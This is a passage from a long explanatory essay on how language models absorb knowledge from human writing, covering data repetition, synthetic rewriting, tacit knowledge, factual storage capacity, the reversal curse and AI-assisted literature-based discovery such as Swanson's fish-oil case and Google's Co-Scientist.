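A much more optimistic estimate comes from research on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage rather than to predict the next one. Ni, Liu and colleagues calculated in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) that such a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse. They extrapolated far beyond their training sets, which had at most about 260 billion tokens, and a pass that does no harm may still teach the model almost nothing. Xu and colleagues also found that diffusion models lost most of their reported advantage over ordinary models once both were trained with strong weight decay.

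The advice to stop at three to five passes doesn't apply directly to the largest models. In the tests above, the models that Lovelace and colleagues recommended had between 1.4 and 4.4 parameters for every distinct token. DeepSeek's larger model has about 0.05, if its 33 trillion tokens are mostly distinct, so by the simple formula each extra pass should harm it far less. Developers will reach the ratios in these tests if they keep enlarging their models without finding more text.

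### Machine rewriting

Developers also have language models rewrite existing pages, for example as encyclopedia articles, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. The rewritten page should contain the same facts in different words. About 6.5 trillion of the machine-made tokens for Trinity Large were rewritten web text. Nvidia at first rewrote only the best web pages. It then rewrote pages of the next grade down from 110 snapshots of the web, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

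Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting helps when text is scarce. They trained a small model on 200 million tokens of web text and had a larger model write up to 32 new versions of each page to add to the training data. With all 32 versions, the small model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and more versions would probably have added little. Joining the versions of each page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64.

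Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. They trained their rewriting models to stay faithful to the source and focus on material the student model had not yet learned. In student models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, the rewrites made the original text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition did. Part of the difference probably comes from the baseline, since Kim and colleagues first tuned repetition and weight decay to get the most out of the real text.

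A rewriting model may also add things it learned from other text. Both studies used rewriters that had trained on far more text than the student. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then trained a new model of the same size on those tokens plus the rewrites. With the originals alone, a model of 3 billion parameters got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites beat the best result from the originals at every model size they tried. Since the rewriter had seen no outside text, the gain must have come from learning the same pages more thoroughly.

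Another experiment in the same study suggests that a student can gain knowledge from its rewriter that its own text lacks. The rewriter had trained on good collections of mathematics and code, which were missing from the student's web text. As the researchers increased the computation, the share of rewrites in the training data that worked best rose from under 10% to 32% for general text. For mathematics and code it rose to 100%, meaning the student did best when trained on rewrites alone. The student also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training computation, but it remained far behind on code.

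Rewriting has limits that more computation won't remove. Careless training on model output can degrade later models, which is why DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data. Rewriting also cannot recover a fact that no available page contains.

### What people know and haven't written

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on speed and angle of lean. Most cyclists could not state this rule, and memorizing it would not enable someone to ride.

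Laboratory science depends on the same sort of skill. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had recently announced. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that no team built a working laser from published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one, and advice from go-betweens who had not built one was not enough.

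Some of what passed between laboratories was knowledge that neither side knew it had. One lead in the laser's circuit had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show the length of the leads. Some early builders got this right only because they had copied the layout of a working machine. A model trained on every paper about a new device is in roughly the same position as Collins's unsuccessful teams. Its position improves with time because practitioners and sociologists eventually write some of this knowledge down, as has happened with the short lead.

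Henrich gives the preparation of bitter manioc, a root crop containing compounds that release cyanide, as an example of a method that people copy without knowing why it works. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook might reasonably skip the other steps, which would slowly poison the family over years. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they did not bring the full procedure, and chronic poisoning followed. A written recipe could have preserved the steps without explaining them. An AI designer that inherits such a recipe has to decide whether an unexplained step is superstition or the reason the method works, and the text may not contain enough information to tell.

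Failures are also missing from the written record, because few people publish them. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared 74 trials registered with the American drug regulator with the published literature. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they had succeeded. In design work, people repeat failures that others didn't publish. Records of failures can be useful. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a program on both the failed and the successful reactions in old laboratory notebooks. The conditions it chose for making new crystals succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those the chemists chose using their own judgement.

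Companies, including AI developers, withhold other knowledge on purpose. Islam and Zaman's audit included 27 releases whose developers published little beyond the model itself, and none of these came with the training code or an adequate breakdown of the data by subject. Documentation also tends to get thinner between successive releases in the same family, with 38 items of information lost and 28 gained across those the auditors compared. An AI trained on public text therefore learns a patchy account of how people build AI, though a developer can fill the gaps in its own model's knowledge with internal documents.

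Finished work also omits much of the reasoning that produced it. A proof or a design report usually gives the shortest route to the result, without the wrong turns or the hunches that ended them. Kim and colleagues tried to restore some of this reasoning. They split each page at several points and had a model write out reasoning that could lead from the text before the split to the text after it. This worked better than any of their rewriting methods, making the real text worth 1.80 times as much. But the inserted reasoning is a plausible reconstruction, and the original author may have reasoned quite differently.

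### Buying the missing knowledge

Paying people to write enough to replace the web would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for scarce, valuable knowledge makes more sense, and a market for it has grown quickly. Snorkel AI, which used to sell tools for labelling data, now sells finished training sets to AI developers and drug companies. According to Yao, its revenue grew 18-fold in a year and its valuation passed $3.5 billion.

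Snorkel's experts first set out the standards of their field. Software applies these standards as rules to a small number of real cases to produce data in bulk, and a model adds more under supervision. In a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a specialist wrote eight rules for sorting patient records by HER2 status, which helps determine what breast cancer treatments will work. The team refined the rules against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand, and the resulting system was right 93% of the time.

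The labels may matter more than the rules, because an expert can write down only the rules they can state, while the 3,200 judgements also reflect distinctions they make but can't explain. Training on examples therefore gets around part of Polanyi's problem, since nobody has to put the knowledge into words. Mecka AI applies the idea to physical skill. It pays ordinary people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, and sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. Investors valued the two-year-old company at $500 million, which shows that they expect demand, but not yet that robots can learn a trade this way.

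Models have more practical knowledge than the gaps in the written record suggest. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, chosen because their answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, scored 44%. Much of this knowledge was presumably in the record, scattered across more protocols, theses and forum posts than any one virologist has read.

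Answering such questions is easier than doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of language models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. But for most of these beginners, good advice from a model or the internet did not replace practice in the laboratory.

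## How pretraining puts the record into a model

After training, whatever a language model has inherited from the written record is in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. It doesn't keep a copy of the text. The parameters can hold only a limited amount, and training stores some kinds of knowledge in them much more reliably than others.

### What one sentence changes

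Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Lead melts at 327 °C, or 621 °F", and the computer has reached the words "Lead melts at". It first turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through dozens of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "at" comes to reflect that the sentence is about lead and melting. The second step, the feed-forward network, acts much like a table of memories. Its units respond to particular patterns, such as lead together with melting, by changing the list to make certain tokens more likely. After the last layer, the computer converts the list for "at" into a probability for every possible next token.

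Early in training, the model might give "327" a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. In bits, it is

−log₂(0.001) ≈ 10,

which means that the model is about ten yes-or-no answers away from the right number. The computer then works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

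new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss.

One step might raise the probability only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But lead's melting point also appears in tables, solder catalogues and exam questions, and each appearance pushes the parameters in a similar direction. If the probability eventually reaches 90%, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits, and the parameters hold almost 10 bits of information about lead's melting point. This information is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, so no single parameter contains the number 327.

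The model can also learn "621" by learning to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The training text contains a huge number of paired temperatures that all follow the same rule: multiply by 1.8 and add 32. Storing the pairs separately would take more room with each new pair. If the parameters come to carry out the conversion instead, they take the same room however many pairs there are, and the model can also convert temperatures it never saw in training. An adjustment that improves the conversion helps with every pair, so these adjustments accumulate during training. The model learns methods this way without anyone labelling them as methods.

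Memorizing passages and learning general patterns compete for the same parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on increasingly large collections of web text. The models memorized particular passages until they reached their capacity. Models trained on still more text memorized less of each passage and predicted unseen passages better. One explanation is that a full model can improve only by using the same parameters for many passages.

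Developers have improved much more at fitting methods into a model of a given size than at fitting in facts. The model size needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same trend in factual recall, using 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If facts had followed the trend, recall at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Better training can help a model find a shorter way to do arithmetic, but a list of unrelated founding dates has no pattern that would let the model shorten it.

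### How many facts fit

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need training text whose information they can count exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They chose everything at random except the place of work, which followed from the employer. Software then wrote short biographies from these facts, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

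Each invented biography contains about 48 bits of information. The birth date has 67,200 possible values, which makes 16 bits. The 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers add about 31, and the choice of pronoun adds one. The wording doesn't count, and the names add only a few bits. For each model they trained, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did, then divided that by its number of parameters. With enough training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one biography takes up about 24 parameters.

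Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, to reach 2 bits. After 100 exposures, they reached 1 bit. Junk text reduced storage far more. When it made up seven eighths of the training tokens, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, shrank the loss from twentyfold to twofold. This is another reason for developers to filter web text as heavily as they do.

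Morris and colleagues estimated raw storage and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much shorter a description of each string became with the help of the trained model. A model gets full credit in this test for continuing a string it has seen, even if it can do nothing else with the string. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, and they had found that models trained on such varied biographies can answer questions about them, so their figure of 2 is an estimate of usable factual knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for models that memorized random labels.

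| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 42 billion of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and the model could hold more than 140 times that. But it could not hold all the text it trains on. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to roughly 130,000 gigabytes, and even compressed to a tenth of that size, they would need about fifty times the space the model has. A model therefore has to discard most of the wording, though it can keep much of the content.

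These totals are rough, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times as large. They also apply only under ideal conditions. Most facts on the web appear fewer than 1,000 times, and a real model needs much of its capacity for grammar, reasoning and other abilities.

### Facts that the record mentions rarely

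Early research found that language models learned rare facts badly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. Only about a third of the documents in a sample contained the full answer, so the models had seen these facts even less often than the counts suggest. Kandpal and Deng's team also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that rarity itself caused the failures.

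Bigger models did better, but performance improved only slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM had, to do well on rare facts.

Recent results are much better for facts that are obscure but well documented. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the page's text up to where the fact appeared and had it supply the fact. To test retrieval, they asked ordinary questions without the page. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models from OpenAI and Google, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not retrieve 25% to 33% without reasoning first. For the leading models, storage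 was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but retrieval was often more than 25 points lower.

The scoring makes the gap look larger, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two easy tests, but as known only if it passed all four harder ones. Still, letting the models reason before they answered recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't retrieve directly, so the models did contain much of that knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two explanations for why reasoning helps with simple questions that have nothing to work out. The extra tokens allow more computation, and the model often writes down related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve.

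The rarest facts are probably missing from the models altogether. Li tested 201 models on questions in seven grades of obscurity, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. In the hardest grade, which included questions about computer scientists whose work had 10 to 50 citations, the best models answered 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. Reasoning helped most with moderately hard questions and not at all in the hardest grade, as one would expect if the models had never stored those answers. This grade matters to a designer because the one useful report on an unusual failure may have about as few citations as those computer scientists' work.

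Training can also go well beyond repeating the text that contains a rare fact. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model invent ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline, making analogies or testing itself, and then apply them to write new training text. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and obscure questions whose answers were in a selected set of Wikipedia pages.

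| Training on the selected pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the pages | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

A score of 66% matches what the original model achieved when given the right page, but the selected pages were only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues applied the method to all 6 million articles, they generated a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article, and the score on a wider set of similar questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. This beat a model with 405 billion parameters but was far below 66%. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, 8 billion parameters should be enough to store everything in English Wikipedia, so the difficulty at this scale seems to be learning and recalling the facts more than a lack of capacity.

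### Facts learned in one direction

Language models often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. A person who learns that lead melts at 327 °C can usually also say which metal melts at that temperature. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 97% of the time when asked for the composer of such a work, but was right only 0.1% of the time when asked what the named person had done. Larger models and paraphrased training sentences didn't help. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A model could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in its prompt, so the problem was in how training had stored the fact.

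A very simple model shows the cause. Its parameters form a table with a column for each word in the prompt and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Lead melts at 327 °C" raises the entry in the column for "lead" and the row for "327". Asking which metal melts at 327 °C uses a different entry, in the column for "327" and the row for "lead". Training has left that entry no higher than the ones for tin or zinc. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a one-layer model fails in this way.

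They also found that, oddly, it helps to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information, but training tends to find the simplest table that fits the data, and with the extra sentences the simplest table has the reverse entries filled in. In a real model with a billion parameters, adding them raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. An earlier remedy, from *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), was to train on every text both forwards and backwards.

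Such remedies may add a second fact without connecting it to the first. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained the ordinary way still score near zero on reversed facts. Models did much better when training sometimes hid the name that came first in a sentence and made them fill it in. But these models stored a fact and its reverse far apart, and in one type of model the two were as different as two unrelated facts.

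The curse is milder in practice because most popular facts appear on the web in both directions. Calderon and colleagues also found that models recognized the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests as well as they recognized other answers. They may have done this without having stored the reverse. If "lead" is among the options, a model can recall lead's melting point in the usual direction and check that it matches the question.

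Designers often have to work in the hard direction. Handbooks list the properties of each material, but an engineer usually starts with the properties and needs to find the material. A model can partly get around this by reasoning through candidates one at a time, or by searching a database and putting the results in its prompt. However, it first has to generate the right candidates, and it is likely to miss an obscure alloy.

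### A model's education and a person's

People inherit knowledge much more slowly. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can respond by studying longer, specializing more narrowly, or working in larger teams. Jones found all three trends among American inventors in the late twentieth century. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6%, and the average team grew by about 17%. A companion study, *Age and Great Invention* (2010), estimated that Nobel Prize winners and other great innovators began contributing at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

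A model learns from the literature of every field in one training run, which takes months. Copying the trained model takes far less time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in under half an hour.

In the earlier formula, this is mainly a level effect, because every copy starts with a large K₀. It is also partly a rate effect, because the burden of knowledge lowers r for people. As K grows, they must spend more of their lives learning and have less time to add to it. The direct loss is modest. An innovator who works until 65 has 34 productive years if they start at 31, compared with 42 if they start at 23. Recovering those eight years would raise lifetime output by about a quarter if every year were equally productive.

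Breadth could be worth more than the saved years. A problem that needs metallurgy, fluid dynamics and patent law takes three specialists, who have to explain their fields to one another, while one model has been trained on all three. The benefit depends on the depth of the model's knowledge, which is thinnest where specialists know the most. Copies of a model also share the same gaps. Li could identify models with common parameters partly because they gave the same wrong answers about rare facts. A hundred engineers have had different educations, so one of them may know what the others missed.

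### Library or designer

Some researchers think a model consists entirely of what it inherits from human writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, *Science*, 2025) argues that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know and leaves out most of the detail, and a model summarizes text in a similar way. On this view, someone who gets a chatbot to write a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

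Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, says more bluntly that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a card catalogue. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored, such as the alphabet, which millions of people can use even though they could never have invented it. Shalizi, who wrote a further piece with Farrell on the argument in March 2026, says that models offer "stored and accumulated intellect". If this is right, a model has an enormous K₀ and an r of zero, though it could still raise the r of the people who use it.

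Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested the idea in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). In one problem, children aged three to seven, adults and several language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which most people associate with compasses; a teapot, whose round base can be traced; and a stove, which is no use. Across such problems, children chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 96%, GPT-4 about 76%, and an earlier OpenAI model only about 9%. Random choice would have scored 33%, so the earlier model was evidently picking the object usually associated with the missing tool.

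Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, attributes the children's advantage to their contact with the world. A child can try the teapot and see what happens, while a model has only text that other people wrote after trying things. This is a good reason to expect models to do poorly on unfamiliar physical problems, but the experiment is weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children in 2023, and it had improved on the earlier model by much more than that.

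The usual reply to the library view is that predicting a text well can require a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. To predict that name reliably, a model has to follow the clues. Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. The temperature example is a simpler case, since the easiest way to predict "621" is to do the conversion.

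In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues showed that training can produce such a model. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a board. It learned to make legal moves almost all the time, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers with an error of about 2%. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which would not happen if it were only looking up old games.

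Othello is an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board. A paper about a chemical reaction leaves out most of what happened in the flask, and a model can often predict its wording from how chemists usually write, without representing the chemistry. As the reversal curse shows, a model may learn a shortcut where a person would have understood the fact. So pretraining can produce more than a library, but how much more has to be measured field by field. The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are strong evidence against an r of zero, although those systems had also gone through reinforcement learning.

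Shalizi notes that developers can train a model toward something other than the patterns of its training text, and sees huge possibilities in this. The *Science* article also leaves more room for discovery than the card catalogue does. Farrell and colleagues expect that models, because they bring together so many people's work, may find connections between fields that no person has noticed.

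## Discoveries already implied by published work

A model can go beyond what any person knows by combining findings that no one has read together. If one group of researchers shows that A changes B, and another shows that B affects C, then A might affect C. People may have missed this link because hardly anyone reads both sets of papers. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such unnoticed conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge" in a 1986 essay. A language model has often trained on both sets. If it draws a correct conclusion from them, it adds to the knowledge stock (r in the earlier formula), even though all the premises came from people.

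### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut, and the fingers turn white and numb. Swanson's best-known argument, also from 1986, connected the syndrome with fish oil through the thickness of the blood:

1. Fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid, which can make blood less viscous.
2. Some patients with Raynaud's have abnormally viscous blood.
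3. Fish oil might therefore help them.

Other effects of fish oil on blood and blood vessels supported the same conclusion. The two sets of papers were also isolated from each other. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a review of ten years of this work, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) explain that they consider two sets of papers isolated if neither cites the other and other papers rarely or never cite them together. A doctor may have thought of the link privately, but apparently nobody had published it.

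The argument could be wrong, because thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser wanted only to draw attention to links worth testing.

A clinical trial soon tested this one. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the cold test stopped causing attacks in 5 of 11 on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

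Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted the trial as support for the method. That seems fair, but a difference of four patients is weak evidence for a treatment, and it had little effect on medicine. About 15 years later, a literature search described in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one was the trial itself, and the fifth found no significant benefit in patients with a blood disorder that can cause Raynaud's.

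Swanson's second medical case received more support. He linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity in the brain's cortex that may contribute to migraine. By 1996, more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements.

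Published work can imply risks that no one has noticed. Some evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found indirect evidence that it could also worsen patients' thinking. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists other possibilities, such as a published result that refutes a hypothesis without anyone noticing.

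### Five quadrillion pairs

The number of possible connections is enormous. A collection of n papers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 million papers, a round figure for the scientific literature, contain

100,000,000 × 99,999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 5,000,000,000,000,000

pairs, or 5 quadrillion. A person who spent one second on each would need about 160 million years. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would finish in two months, so the main difficulty isn't looking at them all.

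Almost all of these pairs are worthless, which makes the useful ones hard to find. Suppose one pair in a billion holds a useful connection that nobody has noticed, for a total of 5 million discoveries. If a program recognized all of them and wrongly approved only one worthless pair in a thousand, it would still approve 5 trillion worthless pairs, and researchers testing its suggestions would succeed about once in a million attempts. For half the suggestions to be good, the program could wrongly approve no more than one worthless pair in a billion.

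Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, listed the words that the titles of two sets of papers had in common, after removing about 5,000 uninformative ones. The user then decided which of the listed words were meaningful. Programs that ranked the connections automatically did poorly. When one ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared links, fish oil came 1,025th, behind vague entries such as "blood" and "females". A statistical measure that favoured more specific links put it 1,512th.

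*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that learned to discard unhelpful linking concepts. Using only papers from before 1986, it cut the concepts from 1,852 to 47. Fish oil rose from 128th to 45th under the better of two ranking rules. A laboratory could perhaps test 45 ideas for one disease, but it couldn't do that for all of them.

Unlike a program that only counts shared words, a language model has learned a good deal of physiology from text, so it can reject many chains that make no medical sense.

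### Testing the suggestions in a laboratory

Google built Co-Scientist to find and select hypotheses in this way. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025; published in *Nature* in May 2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe how copies of Google's Gemini model take on different roles. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, some criticize them, and others combine or improve the best. The system also compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and gives each an Elo rating, as used in chess.

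Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's output rose as it used more computation, but these ratings come from the model's own judgement. Human experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 problems, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

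The laboratory tests are more informative. One began by pairing 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. That made 78,200 pairs, a tiny search compared with the whole literature. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose five drugs based on the system's top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Doctors had already tried one of the three, binimetinib, on patients with advanced disease, with limited success.

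In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, had a substantial effect. The table gives the concentration that produced half the maximum effect, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
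| Control cells without leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

The first result is promising because the drug affected KG-1a cells at an eighteenth of the concentration that affected the control cells. But the drug would harm the control cells at doses too low to work on the last two leukaemia lines. Co-Scientist noted that researchers had already studied the protein that KIRA6 blocks in this leukaemia, so the new step was linking that protein to a particular drug. One success in three is also hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen by experts alone would work.

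In another test, Co-Scientist made a connection between fields. It proposed three new targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and drugs that act on them. Two of the drugs reduced fibrosis in liver tissue grown in the laboratory without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved for a cancer. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that drugs that work on cells often fail in patients.

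### Predicting what researchers did next

Laboratory tests are slow, so some studies check a model's ideas against what researchers later published. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 17,000 papers and had a model identify two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas each paper combined. Other models then had to predict the later paper's insight from summaries of its parents. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students.

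| Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to imitate real insights | 5.01 |
| GIANTS-4B, the same model after reinforcement learning | 5.97 |

A score of 5 or 6 means that a prediction partly overlaps with the real insight but misses at least one core mechanism or makes mismatched assumptions. So even the best model usually came close to the real insight without reaching it. Its own idea could still be good, since two papers can lead to many good ideas.

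He-Yueya and colleagues used only papers on language research for the reinforcement learning, yet scores also rose in physics, biology and economics. The model may have partly learned the style of the answers, but imitation training should also teach style, and that training raised the score by only a quarter of a point. The Gemini models had no special training for the task, so the table doesn't show that small models are generally better at it.

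The test also leaves out the problem of selecting which pair to examine. Picking one pair out of 5 quadrillion takes about 52 yes-or-no answers, and here the researchers supplied all of them. Mao (2026) tried to test selection in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*. Mao collected about 2,500 pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of planets around other stars, and used software to extract claims from 100 of them and look for claims in tension with each other.

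The system found 161 pairs of possible contradictions. A human reviewer examined the top 16 and found only one real contradiction: two teams had measured winds on the same planet at about 8 and 1.7 kilometres per second. The system then used this case and weaker signals, such as conclusions that rested on one dataset, to produce ten questions. A person edited some of them. Mao compared the questions with papers from 2021 to 2026. Researchers had answered two, partly addressed seven, and raised the tenth without settling it. One of the answers was that a planet's surprisingly low level of water had been an artefact of the analysis.

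Getting some response to all ten questions is less impressive than it sounds, because astronomers keep studying the best-known planets and Mao found the later papers partly by searching for those planets. Mao did not compare these questions with questions from another source. Hindsight may have helped too, because the language model that worked on the old papers had probably been trained on newer ones. One edited question was whether the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in December 2021, had confirmed an earlier prediction.

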